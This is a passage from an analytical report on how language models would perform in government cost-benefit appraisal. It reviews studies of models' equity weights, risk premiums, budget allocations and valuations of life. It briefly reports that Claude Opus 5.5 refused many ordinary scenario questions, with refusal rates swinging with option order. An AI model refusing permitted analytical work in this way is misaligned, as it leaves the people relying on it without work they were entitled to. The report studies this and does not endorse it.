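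Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, tested whether such preferences carry over from one task to another. They gave models 24 personas with different priorities, estimated each one's preferences from 15 standard tasks, and then had them play three games about shared resources. The estimates from the tasks did not consistently predict play in the games, although a statistical model fitted to one game helped predict play in the others. The result may not apply fully to a neutral adviser, because players in these games also look after their own payoff, but it suggests that an auditor should measure ε in a task that resembles an appraisal.

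Models may also fail to find an equal division that they would choose if they saw it. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, asked four models to find the fairest way to divide goods among people who valued them differently. They ran each problem 100 times and compared the answers with those of people in an earlier experiment. In one problem, the planner also had 5 units of money to share out, and the goods had these values:

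| | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Person 2 | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Person 3 | 50 | 5 | 45 |

If each person gets the good with their own number and Person 2 also gets the money, everyone ends up with 45, for a total of 135. A planner could raise the total to 140 by giving Person 3 both the first and third goods, but Person 1 would then get at most the 5 units of money. Among people, 55.1% chose the equal division. GPT-4o proposed it in 8% of runs and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B never did. In a problem without money, 32.6% of people chose the perfectly equal division, compared with one GPT-4o run in 100 and no runs of the other models.

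Hosseini and Khanna then gave the models a menu of four or five divisions, including the equal one. GPT-4o now chose the equal division more than 60% of the time in every problem, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose it more than 70% of the time in all but one. Gemini and Llama still almost never chose it. The models' explanations with the original answers suggest that the menu helped because they had often handed out goods one at a time to whoever valued them most, which rarely leads to an equal result, and had made mistakes in comparing values.

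All four models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably find the equal division more often. The contrast still matters for appraisal, because a model might either draw up the options or choose from a shortlist. The same model could recommend the most equal option on a shortlist but leave it out when drawing up the options.

Experiments that tell the model what to maximise avoid this confusion, but they measure only how well it pursues that goal. In *LLM Economist* (2025), a model set tax rates for a simulated population, aiming to raise a given measure of social welfare. Its rates raised that measure by 93% over the American tax schedule, compared with 114% for a conventional method with a grid search. This suggests that a model can pursue a distributional goal once somebody has chosen one.

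### Need, blame and the model's own share

The official weight depends only on income, but models that hand out aid also respond to why people are poor. *FairFund-Bench* (2026) had models rate requests for help, rank them and divide money between them. When dividing the money, the median model gave $165 more to requests that cited structural causes than to requests in which people had caused their own difficulties. The gap grew to $280 when models were asked who would benefit most from the funds, and to $381 when they were asked who was most deserving.

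According to the benchmark's documentation, the dollar amounts depend on the wording. But any gap means that two people with the same income can get different weights, which the Treasury's formula rules out. An auditor who described one household as laid off and another as having gambled away its savings would therefore measure something besides ε. Plain descriptions that differ only in income avoid this problem.

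In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, whether they found their own share of some treasure acceptable. Each model answered 1,500 questions that matched those put to 150 people. The models agreed with the corresponding person 55% to 67% of the time (61% for GPT-5.6 Terra) and generally set a stricter standard for a fair share. When offered a swap, they almost never gave up value to help somebody else, whereas people sometimes did.

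The question also affected which standard the models used. Han and colleagues read the reasoning of three models. When asked whether a share was acceptable, the models tended to check whether it was at least a quarter of the total, or whether they would prefer anyone else's share. When asked whether to keep the share or swap it, and shown what everyone had, they looked for their own best deal. An appraisal could likewise get a different answer depending on whether it asks which option is "acceptable" to a poorer region or which option the region would pick.

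### What the British public thinks

A department might prefer to compare a model with the public rather than the Treasury. For *What is the public's social welfare function?*, Layard and Oparina (2026) surveyed 2,068 British adults about life satisfaction, which people report on a scale from 0 to 10. Respondents rated how important it is to raise someone by one point from different starting levels, with the step from 2 to 3 fixed at 100. The median rating was 83 for the step from 3 to 4, 60 for the step from 7 to 8, and 49 for the step from 9 to 10.

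Layard and Oparina summarise the answers with a curve in which the value of an extra point is proportional to the person's satisfaction raised to the power −α. The median estimate of α is 0.48. This may be too low, because 21% of respondents said the questions made no sense to them at all, and this group mostly gave every step the same value. Among people who said the questions made complete sense, α was 0.61.

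The Treasury's ε of 1.3 measures how quickly an extra pound loses its value as income rises, while the survey's 0.48 measures how much less an extra point of satisfaction matters when it goes to someone more satisfied. The gap between the two figures therefore doesn't show that the public cares less about inequality than the Treasury does. Both could even apply together. Suppose one household has half the income of another, and its members rate their lives at 6 instead of 7. The Treasury's ε makes a pound worth 2.46 times as much to the poorer household. Adding the public's priority for less satisfied people would multiply this by (7 ÷ 6)^0.48, or 1.08, for a total of about 2.65.

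Surveys about income are closer to the Treasury's scale, but their results depend heavily on the method. Layard and Oparina report that α for income is usually between 0.1 and 0.5 when people say whether they approve of taking money from a richer person and giving a different amount to a poorer one. It ranges from 1 to more than 3 when people choose between a society that is richer on average and one that is more equal. The test with households on £20,000 and £40,000 resembles the first method. A model that switched at £1.25 would have an ε of 0.32, in line with people's answers to that kind of question and far below the official weight.

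The same problem affects life satisfaction. Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2026), in *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, had 300 British adults choose between a guaranteed level of satisfaction and a gamble over better and worse ones. Layard and Oparina compared these results with those of their own survey, setting the value of moving someone from 2 to 4 at 100. Moving someone from 8 to 10 was worth more than 50 in their survey, but only about 2 to 12 in the gambles. A model that matched the public's answers on one of these tests would fail to match them on the other.

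### Wrong weights and missing weights

A model can do more damage by leaving out equity weights than by using the wrong ε. Suppose again that the flood wall's beneficiaries are 20% richer than the roads'. At the current 3% discount rate and without weights, which is equivalent to an ε of 0, the roads' benefits are worth £125 million and the wall's £137 million, so a model would recommend the wall. With an ε of 1.3, the wall's benefits fall to £108 million, less than the roads'. A model that wrongly used an ε of 1 would value the wall's benefits at £114 million and still recommend the roads, as it would with any ε above roughly 0.5.

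The causes are likely to differ too. A model that uses 1.4 probably learned it from the 2023 American guidance, and giving it the right number should fix the problem. A model that uses no weights may be copying what appraisers do. Freeman and Groom's review found that British departments apply weights inconsistently. Layard and Oparina note that evaluations based on wellbeing typically count a one-point gain equally for everyone, and Cooper and colleagues describe averaging satisfaction scores as "rarely justified and often implicit". A model trained on such documents would learn to leave weights out, even if it could state the Treasury's formula.

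An unweighted draft is therefore weak evidence that a model values a pound equally whoever receives it. The model may have lacked the information it needed, since calculating a weight requires knowing who benefits and what they earn. An auditor can distinguish between these explanations by putting the beneficiaries' incomes in the brief, asking for an appraisal, and giving the model the two-household choice in a separate session. If the choices imply an ε near 1.3 and the appraisal still has no weights, the model has left out a value judgment that it applies when asked to choose. The department then has to decide whether it wants weights in its appraisals, which it may never have settled for its human analysts.

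## Attitudes to risk in models' choices and advice

A coin toss that pays £20 or nothing has an expected value of £10. If someone is indifferent between the toss and a guaranteed £8, their certainty equivalent is £8 and their risk premium is the £2 difference.

The falling value of extra money can explain very little of that £2. For a person with £30,000 and logarithmic utility, the premium on this toss would be about a sixth of a penny. For sums this small, most reasonable attitudes to risk lead to the same choices, so a test that offers a model a few pounds reveals little about how it would treat a large project.

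### When a government should mind risk

The Arrow-Lind theorem, the classic defence of using expected values in public appraisal, depends on how quickly a risk premium shrinks when people share a gamble. With logarithmic utility, one person's premium on a modest gamble is roughly σ² ÷ 2c, where σ is the standard deviation of the payoff (its typical distance from the average) and c is what the person has to spend. If n people share the gamble equally, each one's σ falls to σ ÷ n. Adding up their premiums gives:

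total premium = n × (σ ÷ n)² ÷ 2c = σ² ÷ 2nc

The total deduction for risk approaches zero as the number of taxpayers sharing it grows. Suppose again that the flood wall has an even chance of yielding half or one and a half times its expected benefits. At the current 3% discount rate, those benefits average £137 million, with a standard deviation of £69 million. If 40 million taxpayers with £30,000 each share the risk, it justifies a total deduction of about £2,000.

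The theorem covers only risk that the government takes on, but if the wall might fail, the people behind it bear that risk. With 10,000 households at £30,000 each, the premium comes to about £8 million, and the wall would still be worth more than the roads, at £129 million against £125 million.

Systematic risk is the other exception. Suppose a project pays its higher amount in booms, when everyone has 5% more than average to spend, and its lower amount in slumps, when everyone has 5% less. Each taxpayer's share is still tiny, but the project pays more when a pound is worth about 5% less to them and pays less when a pound is worth about 5% more. The deduction is 5% of £69 million, or £3.4 million. Adding taxpayers doesn't reduce it, because each person's loss shrinks only as fast as the number of people grows.

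| Who bears the risk of the £137 million project | Adjustment for risk |
|---|---|
| 10,000 local households | −£8 million |
| 40 million taxpayers, payoff unrelated to the economy | −£2,000 |
| 40 million taxpayers, payoff highest in booms | −£3.4 million |
| 40 million taxpayers, payoff highest in slumps | +£3.4 million |

A good adviser to a government would be almost risk neutral about some projects and cautious about others, depending on who bears the risk and whether it moves with the economy. Experiments on language models rarely specify either, so they measure attitudes to risk only crudely.

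### Choosing portfolios with a single token

Buchanan and Foster's portfolio experiment covers 12 models. A typical question offers one portfolio with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another with 12% and 20%. The model has to answer A or B straight away.

Before a model produces a token, it gives every candidate a score called a logit. At the standard setting, the logits u determine the odds between two answers:

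P(A) ÷ P(B) = e^(u_A − u_B)

Economists have long used an equation of this form to infer people's utilities from their choices. Buchanan and Foster therefore treat the logits as utilities, which they could read directly in seven open models. For the five commercial models, they estimated the same quantities from repeated choices. They then fitted a formula for the value of a portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation σ, both in per cent:

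V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

Every model had a positive β, which means risk aversion. The estimates run from 0.003 for Qwen3-8B to 0.011 for Ministral 3 8B. Such differences can change which of two portfolios is preferred. Suppose one has an expected return of 10% and a standard deviation of 20%, and a riskier one has 16% and 35%. At Claude 4.6 Sonnet's β of 0.005, the certainty equivalents are sure returns of 7.8% and 9.0%, so the riskier portfolio is preferred. At GPT-4o's β of 0.007, they are 6.8% and 5.9%, so the safer one is preferred.

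Buchanan and Foster emphasise differences between developers, but models from the same company can also differ a lot. GPT-4o mini's β is 0.004, and those of the small and large versions of Llama 3.1 are 0.009 and 0.005. The estimates also depend on how the options are worded. When the researchers presented them as a compact list, Ministral's β fell from 0.011 to 0.004, and the small Llama's fell almost to zero. Letting four small models reason first raised two of the estimates and lowered the other two. The evidence that these models are risk averse is therefore stronger than the evidence for any ranking of them by risk aversion.

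The models' choices passed the most basic tests of consistency. No model preferred a portfolio with both a lower return and more risk. Preferences were nearly always transitive, meaning that a model that ranked A above B and B above C also ranked A above C. This held in 86% of tests for Claude 4.5 Haiku and in at least 95% for the other models.

An option's position, which should be irrelevant, sometimes decided the open models' choices. It never did so when one portfolio was clearly better, but it decided 14% of choices that traded return against risk, and 42% when the fitted formula rated the two portfolios equally. Shortlisted options are often close in value because officials have already dropped the weak ones, so this bias could easily affect an appraisal.

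Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both others also changed how strongly models preferred one of the original two. On an index where 1 means no change, the small Llama scored 0.92 and Gemma 4 31B scored 0.12. A score of 0.12 means the odds between the original two changed by a factor of about 15. British shortlists always include "business as usual", which may well be the worst option on the list. If a draft puts its preferred option far ahead of the runner-up, a reviewer could delete the weakest option and ask the model again.

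### Newer models and larger sums

Many newer models are close to risk neutral, at least in simple gambles. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) had models choose between various sure amounts of "tokens", an invented currency, and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. GPT-4.1's certainty equivalent, the sure amount it valued as much as the gamble, was 7.57 tokens, while GPT-5.1's was 9.29 and GPT-5.6's was 9.49. The sure amounts went up in whole tokens, so a risk-neutral model that took a sure 10 over the gamble would score about 9.5.

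In a second experiment, nine models faced the same kind of gamble for themselves and on behalf of a person.

| Model | Certainty equivalent for itself | For a person |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.50 | 9.48 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.64 | 9.46 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 |
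| Qwen3-8B | 9.50 | 9.50 |

Opus 5, Gemini, Kimi, GLM and Llama were reliably more cautious for a person than for themselves. Kimi and Opus 5 gave up about a fifth of the expected value to spare a person the gamble. None of the versions involved a government, so a government department can't tell which column of figures would apply to it.

The risk-neutral models also gave the most consistent answers. Across repeats of the same prompt, the certainty equivalents of Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 had standard deviations below 0.04 tokens, compared with 0.31 for Opus 5. The paper's text calls Opus 5 the more stable model, but a higher standard deviation means more variation. Showing Opus 5 all the sure amounts together instead of one at a time changed its certainty equivalent by about 1.5 tokens.

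Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models choose consistently however a question is worded because they calculate the expected value and follow it. Results from older OpenAI models support this explanation, since those models came closer to risk neutrality when they could reason first or see the options side by side. If the explanation is right, models may stop being risk-neutral when a question looks less like arithmetic.

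The leading models became more risk-averse as the sums grew. Each gamble had an even chance of paying half or one and a half times its expected value, which ranged from $10 to $10 million. GPT-5.6 Sol's risk premium rose from zero at $10 to about 8% at $10 million. The premium rose from about 5% to 15% for Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and from 10% to 24% for Sonnet 5.

That gamble has the same structure as the uncertain flood wall. The roads are worth a certain £125 million and the wall £137 million on average, so a risk premium above about 9% would put the roads first. If the models applied their $10 million premiums to the wall, GPT-5.6 Sol would recommend it and the other three would recommend the roads.

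Someone with logarithmic utility and no wealth beyond the payoff would need a premium of 13%. Opus 5 and Gemini were about that cautious at $10 million. Such caution is sensible advice for most people offered a gamble like this, but a government that spread the risk over taxpayers would need almost no premium.

### Whether test scores predict advice

Before relying on a test like this, a department would want to know whether the test predicts what a model recommends in ordinary prose. In *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026) gave 54 models three kinds of test. The first used psychologists' surveys, which ask how likely someone is to take up activities such as skydiving. The second offered lotteries. The third used dilemmas people had written about from their own lives, such as whether to pay for training and start a new career.

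The researchers kept the 29 models that could do the basic calculations and answered consistently. They also tested 547 people, some of whom wrote the dilemmas and rated pairs of AI replies to them, while others wrote advice themselves. To score written advice, the researchers had another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, judge which of two replies was riskier. For pairs that people had also compared, its verdict exactly matched theirs 66% of the time, compared with 39% expected by chance.

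Overall, models were slightly more cautious than people. They averaged 2.67 out of 7 on the main survey, compared with 3.03 for people, and differed from one another less than half as much as people did. They also favored the safer of two replies more strongly than people did.

Results differed for the small lotteries, which offered a 25%, 50% or 75% chance of $10. People's certainty equivalents averaged 41 cents below the expected value. For models the gap was 18 cents, nearly all of it because the sure amounts rose in whole-dollar steps. Many models treated the question as arithmetic and maximised expected value, so the lotteries did not distinguish between them.

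Fish and colleagues found that the models could be told apart only with prizes of $1,000 or more. On these larger lotteries, the average certainty equivalent was 32% below the expected value. In one question, the user could have $30,000 or a 1% chance of $10 million. Grok 4.20 recommended the gamble and Claude Opus 5 recommended the sure sum. Under logarithmic utility, the gamble is the better choice only for someone who already has more than about $1.4 million. The prompt didn't mention the user's wealth, so the different recommendations may just reflect different assumptions about it.

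Models' choices in even the larger lotteries didn't predict how risky their advice was, but their survey scores did. The scores explained 28% of the variation in how much models preferred riskier replies, compared with under 2% among people. They also predicted how risky the advice that models wrote was, which they did not do for people.

But the effect on written advice is modest. Each extra point on the survey raised the share of replies recommending the riskier course by about five percentage points. The most and least adventurous models were only 1.3 points apart on the survey, so the expected difference between them is six or seven percentage points. The table includes some clear exceptions to this pattern.

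| Model | Survey (1 to 7) | Larger lotteries, relative to expected value | Riskiness of advice (average 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.34 | −13% | +0.53 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.08 | −43% | +0.25 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.57 | −39% | −0.74 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.46 | −40% | +0.65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.06 | −41% | −0.05 |

GPT-4.1 gave the riskiest advice of all 29 models despite a below-average survey score. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the most cautious advice, although it followed expected value most closely in the token gambles. Opus 5 gave fairly adventurous advice on personal dilemmas but was unusually cautious in the gambles. A department choosing the less risk-averse of GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 would get opposite answers from the two studies.

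Fish and colleagues also tested seven newer models, five of which passed the quality checks: Gemini 4 Argon, the Haiku and Sonnet versions of Claude 5.5, and the Sol and Terra versions of GPT-6.1. The survey scores and advice of these five roughly fitted the earlier trend. This is encouraging, but five models are too few to give a precise estimate, and the advice was still about personal dilemmas.

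Personal dilemmas differ from public spending in how widely losses are spread, which is the difference that matters most to Arrow and Lind. Someone who retrains for a new career and fails bears the whole loss, while a taxpayer's share of a failed project may be a few pounds. A model with the right caution for careers advice could therefore be too cautious when advising on transport, so neither a survey score nor a lottery score can replace a test with public projects.

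### Subways, crops and pensions

The closest thing to such a test is a set of scenarios in the benchmark by Mikaelson and colleagues. In one, the model is a city's director of transportation planning and must choose how to build a subway extension. One method takes 7.5 years, and the other has an even chance of taking 3 years or 12. In another, a government adviser in a drought chooses between a crop that yields 4 tonnes per hectare and one that yields 7 or 1. Other scenarios concern school curricula, medical treatments, wildlife and a teachers' pension fund. The researchers varied the sure outcome to find where each model switched between it and the gamble.

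Most models were almost risk neutral in nearly all of the 13 scenarios, seven of which concerned an AI system's own resources or freedom. Opus 5 was the main exception, giving up more than 20% of the expected value in six scenarios. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were strongly risk averse only in the pension fund scenario.

Arrow and Lind's argument does not show that most models treat public risk correctly, because it applies to benefits in money, and these scenarios use years, tonnes and test scores. In a regional drought, the difference between 1 tonne and 4 may be hunger, while the difference between 4 and 7 may only be a surplus. The risk is also systematic for the region, because a failed harvest would make everyone poorer at once. Merely averaging the tonnes accounts for neither point. There is less reason for caution in the subway scenario, unless a long delay does more harm per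 year than a short one.

Newer models seem more likely to ignore the details of a scenario. Mikaelson and colleagues had two other models classify the explanations for thousands of choices. Among answers that followed expected value, the share that never engaged with the scenario rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. Older models usually calculated the expected value too, but more often chose against it because of the circumstances.

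Clearer briefs can make a model's answers more consistent. Much of the variation in the crop scenario came from adding a sentence that told the model to maximise the quantity in question. Rewording hardly changed the answers when the brief stated what would happen below a threshold, such as a bridge closing. Officials who want a model to give weight to a shortage could therefore describe its consequences, and preferably put a value on them, instead of giving only the number of tonnes.

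The pension scenario offers a choice between a fund with a guaranteed yearly return and one that will return either 12% or 2% a year for a decade. When the guaranteed return was 5%, Opus 5 reached opposite conclusions in different runs. In one, it chose the safe fund because a shortfall would hurt teachers and taxpayers. In another, it chose the risky fund, and calculated that even with extreme risk aversion, ten times that of logarithmic utility, the risky fund's certainty equivalent would be about 5.9%, above the guaranteed 5%.

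That calculation is wrong because it treats the gamble as one year's return, when the fund gets the same return for all ten years. The same degree of risk aversion, applied to the fund's final value, gives a certainty equivalent of about 2.8% a year, well below the guaranteed 5%. Part of the disagreement between the two recommendations therefore comes from an arithmetic error, though an auditor who looked only at the recommendations might infer an unstable attitude to risk.

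Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer in a third of the calls in the scenarios about human affairs and 70% of those about AI systems. In one scenario, its refusal rate was 89% or 1%, depending on which option came first. The researchers left the model out of their comparison and couldn't establish the cause of the refusals.

No published test of models seems to specify who bears a public project's risk and whether the payoff moves with the economy. An auditor could build one by giving a model the four cases in the flood wall table and finding its certainty equivalent for each. The size of the adjustments for risk depends on how quickly the value of extra money falls as people get richer, and Freeman and Groom's figure of 1.25 would make each adjustment about a quarter larger. The pattern would stay the same, with almost no deduction when taxpayers share a risk unrelated to the economy and an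 increase when the project pays most in slumps. All the payoffs should fall in the current year, because the official discount rate already includes an allowance for systematic risk, and applying it to later payoffs would count that risk twice.

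## How models divide a budget and value what it buys

Discount rates, equity weights and deductions for risk adjust benefits that someone has already chosen to count and price. Suppose £2 million of the flood wall's £7 million in annual benefits comes from preventing an average of one death a year. At the current 3% discount rate, the wall's benefits are worth £137 million and the roads' £125 million. A model that valued the prevented deaths a third lower would value the wall's benefits at £124 million, just below the roads'. If it left the deaths out, the wall's benefits would total £98 million, less than the wall costs.

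Officials usually price such deaths with the value of a statistical life, which they estimate from what people would pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay £20 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying this year, together they would pay £2 million to prevent one expected death.

### Twelve spending areas in Spain and Germany

The most direct evidence on what models choose to fund comes from Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Social Policy of Large Language Models*. In April 2026 they told GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 that each was "a public policy expert" and asked each to divide a national social budget of $390 billion for Spain and $1.2 trillion for Germany. The prompt listed 72 spending lines in 12 areas, from pensions to justice, and asked for a percentage and a short justification for each line. Each model answered six times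 per country, for 48 budgets in total.

On average, the models gave pensions and older people 15.3% of the budget in Spain and 14.1% in Germany, while European countries spend about 40% to 45% of their social budgets on them. Claude came closest, with 25.6% in Spain and 19.7% in Germany, and GPT-4o gave about 8% in both. The models gave employment about twice its actual share and housing more than four times its actual share, although the researchers had predicted that they would give housing too little.

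They conclude that the models act as "mirrors of public debate rather than of fiscal reality", since newspapers cover the housing crisis more than pension contributions. That is plausible, but they didn't measure how often any topic appears in the news or in training data, and the study's design could explain much of the pattern.

The models' budgets and the benchmark aren't directly comparable because they cover different areas. The benchmark's actual spending shares cover pensions, health, family, unemployment, disability and housing, which already add up to about 94%. The models also had to fund education, justice, the environment and several other areas from the same total. It is fairer to compare how money is split among only the five areas that clearly match. The result is approximate because the paper doesn't say which country some of the averages refer to.

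| Area | Models | Actual | Models, five areas only | Actual, five areas only | Even split over 72 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pensions and older people | 15.3% | 42.5% | 26% | 49% | 6.9% |
| Health | 18.6% | 27.5% | 31% | 32% | 15.3% |
| Family | 5.9% | 9% | 10% | 10% | 8.3% |
| Employment | 11.2% | 5.5% | 19% | 6% | 9.7% |
| Housing | 8.7% | 2% | 15% | 2% | 9.7% |

On this basis the shortfalls in health and family spending almost disappear. Pensions still get only about half their actual share, and the excess for housing and employment grows.

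As the last column suggests, the number of lines for each area may well also have pulled the models' answers towards an even split across the lines. Housing had seven of the 72 lines and pensions had five, so an even split would give housing 9.7% and pensions 6.9%. The models gave housing slightly less, at 8.7%, and GPT-4o gave pensions slightly more, at 7.9%. The models didn't simply split the money evenly, since Claude gave justice only 1.1% in Spain when an even split would give it 5.6%. Merging the seven housing lines into one would test this explanation. If housing's share then fell sharply, its apparent priority would have come from the form and not from a view about housing.

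The prompt also described each country's problems, including a housing crisis and youth unemployment of about 28% in Spain, and housing shortages in large cities in Germany. These descriptions were a good reason to spend more on housing, but they can't fully explain the budgets, because both also mentioned ageing and the models still gave pensions far less than their actual share.

### What an actual budget can and can't show

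Even a perfect comparison with actual spending wouldn't show that the models had the wrong values, because the prompt didn't specify whether to account for a country's existing commitments. Pensions take up so much of European budgets largely because governments have promised them to people who paid contributions for decades. Cutting Spain's pension share from 42.5% to 15.3% would take about $106 billion a year from pensioners, so the models' budgets would be bad advice for next year. They would be easier to defend as a view of what a country should fund if it had no commitments.

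Appraisal estimates what an extra pound would achieve, which is a separate question from how to divide the whole budget. A government may spend 2% of its budget on housing and still get more from the next pound there than from the next pound on pensions. To test how a model judges this, an official could give it the existing budget, mark the legal commitments, and ask where an additional £1 billion should go.

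Claude put pensions ahead of health in Spain and health ahead of pensions in Germany, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek hardly changed their budgets between the two countries. Similar budgets are not obviously a mistake, because the researchers use the same benchmark for both countries, describing the structure of social spending as fairly consistent across Europe. The list of problems also changed with the country, so Claude may have been responding to the list.

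Six runs are enough to establish the largest differences between models. In Spain, all six of Claude's budgets gave pensions between 24% and 26%, while DeepSeek's gave them between 12% and 20%. Smaller differences are harder to trust because the same model's allocations can vary widely between runs. Claude's share for pensions in Germany ranged from 15% to 26%, and DeepSeek's share for health in Spain ranged from 7% to 24%.

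The study's significance tests don't help much. With four models and six runs each, the main statistic (Kruskal-Wallis H, which compares how the groups rank) can't exceed 23, but the paper reports 49.5 for justice. The researchers probably counted every spending line as a separate observation, although the lines in one budget aren't independent because they have to add up to 100%. Some of DeepSeek's answers may also have been missing lines, because it reportedly gave most spending areas in Spain less than any other model did and gave none the most, which is hard to reconcile with complete budgets.

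Claude and DeepSeek had the most similar budgets, with a correlation of 0.99 across the spending lines in Spain, even though one comes from an American company and the other from a Chinese one. But correlation ignores differences in scale, and the two models' pension shares were nine percentage points apart, or about $36 billion a year.

All four models were well behind the leading ones by the end of 2026, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. The study is better evidence that answers to an unspecified budget question vary widely than it is of what a current model would fund.

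### The price of a longer life

Once a model counts something as a benefit, it has to estimate how much that benefit is worth. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) compared how GPT-5.4 and people trade off income against length of life. They used 28 short biographies of invented people, each covering work, family, hobbies and death. They randomly varied the person's income and age at death (from 60 to 90), then asked 2,907 Americans which of two lives they would prefer for themselves. They gave GPT-5.4 the same pairs and instructed it to answer as an adult American. The human results were still unpublished, so the model couldn't have learned them.

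GPT-5.4 predicted a person's choice better than another person did. Two people's choices about the same pair correlated at 0.22, while GPT-5.4's choices correlated with a person's at 0.33 when it answered immediately and 0.36 when it reasoned first. This is partly because people are inconsistent. When they saw the same pair again about four weeks later, their two answers correlated at 0.49, compared with 0.83 for the model answering immediately.

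To separate this noise from real knowledge of what people want, the researchers estimated how often the model identifies the majority's true preference:

accuracy = C ÷ (√(H × M) × (1 − 2d))

C is the correlation between the model's answers and a person's. H is the correlation between repeated answers from the same person, and M is the correlation between repeated answers from the model. d is the average share of people who truly disagree with the majority, about 0.20. For immediate answers, this gives 0.326 ÷ (√(0.489 × 0.832) × 0.592), or 86%. With reasoning, it gives 92%. Both figures have a standard error of about 12 percentage points.

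An appraisal has to put a number on the benefit, so it needs more than the majority's choice. To value a longer life, the researchers divided how strongly choices responded to length of life by how strongly they responded to income. When GPT-5.4 answered immediately, its choices responded 1.84 times as strongly as people's to length of life and 1.27 times as strongly to income. Dividing 1.84 by 1.27 gives 1.45, so the model valued a longer life about 45% more than people did. With reasoning, the figures were 2.02 and 0.89, so it valued a longer life more than twice as much as people did.

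| OpenAI model | Value of a longer life, relative to people | Correlation with a person's choice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reasoning | +126% | 0.36 |
| GPT-5.4, immediate answer | +44% | 0.33 |
| o3 | +42% | 0.36 |
| o4-mini | +21% | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o | −5% | 0.28 |
| GPT-4.1 | −31% | 0.33 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | −51% | 0.27 |
| GPT-4o mini | −72% | 0.26 |

The highest value is about eight times the lowest, even though all of these models come from one company. Models that predicted choices well did not always come close to the human value. GPT-5.4 with reasoning was one of the two best predictors but overestimated the human value the most, while GPT-4o was among the weaker predictors and came closest to it. If GPT-4.1 mini's gap from the human value carried over to the deaths that the flood wall prevents, it would be enough to put the roads first.

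Abdel Haq and colleagues emphasise that GPT-5.4's immediate answers were statistically consistent with human values. But the margin of error is wide, from roughly 2% below the human value to 91% above it, so the result also fits a model that values longer lives 50% more than people do. Telling the model about each respondent's age, family and attitudes did not make it reliably more accurate.

These figures aren't comparable to an official value of a statistical life, which is based on payments for small changes in the risk of death. They measure how much yearly income over a whole lifetime would make up for dying earlier. GPT-5.4 was also answering as a member of the public choosing a life. A model advising a transport department might use a figure from official guidance, in which case its preferences about life stories wouldn't matter.

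### Exchange rates between lives

More notoriously, *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reported that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. The researchers showed models pairs of outcomes and asked them to answer with a single letter which "implied state of the world" they preferred. They presented each pair 20 times, swapping the order half the time. They then gave every outcome a utility score, choosing the set of scores that best explained the models' choices.

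To get an exchange rate, they fitted a curve to the scores for saving N people from each country:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

The slope a measures how much the number of people affects the model's valuation, and b measures how much the model favours that country's people at any given number. If two countries have the same slope, the model values one life from the favoured country as much as e^((gap in b) ÷ a) lives from the other. If the gap in b is 0.5, the exchange rate is 1.6 lives with a slope of 1 and 12 lives with a slope of 0.2. A high rate can therefore mean that a model strongly favours one nationality, or that it has a slight preference and its valuation depends little on how many people are saved. Either would be a serious fault in an appraisal, but they need different corrections.

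The question is also ambiguous about whether the group not chosen dies, so a model could treat it as a choice between two pieces of good news. Someone who would rather hear about a rescue in a country with poor hospitals doesn't necessarily think a life there is worth more.

Mazeika and colleagues found that the scores stayed much the same when they translated the questions, changed the labels or put unrelated computer code before the questions. Giving the model a task has a larger effect. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave similar choices to five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, and let them reason first. They asked for each choice either directly or as part of writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script.

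The broad order of the 50 outcomes hardly changed between settings, with an average correlation of 0.96, but the distances between outcomes changed a great deal. For a typical pair, the ratio of the two utility scores was 2.5 times as large in one setting as in another, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 it was 3.7 times as large. The ranking of lives saved in different regions was among the least stable results. Results from the bare question differed from the others more than those from any setting except Reddit, so the bare question was not a neutral baseline.

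When Trhlik and colleagues compared saving a life with receiving $1 million or $100 million, the ratio of utility scores typically varied by a factor of 1.9 between settings. This ratio is a price only if every extra dollar adds the same utility, which is very unlikely for sums between $1 and $100 million. If utility rises more slowly as the sums grow, the price of a life could change by much more than the near doubling they infer. This is another reason not to compare the results with an official value.

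Newer models show the same contrast between a stable order and unstable amounts. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), rankings fitted to the choices of seven models correctly predicted 94% of held-back choices, and 92% of those about policy outcomes. But *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) found that the amounts models state don't fit any single set of values. To be consistent, a model that estimates a person would pay £50 for one item and £30 for another should also estimate that they would pay £20 to swap the second for the first. A model's ranked shortlist may therefore be fairly robust while the monetary values it gives to benefits, which a cost-benefit analysis depends on, are not.

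### Waiting times and patients

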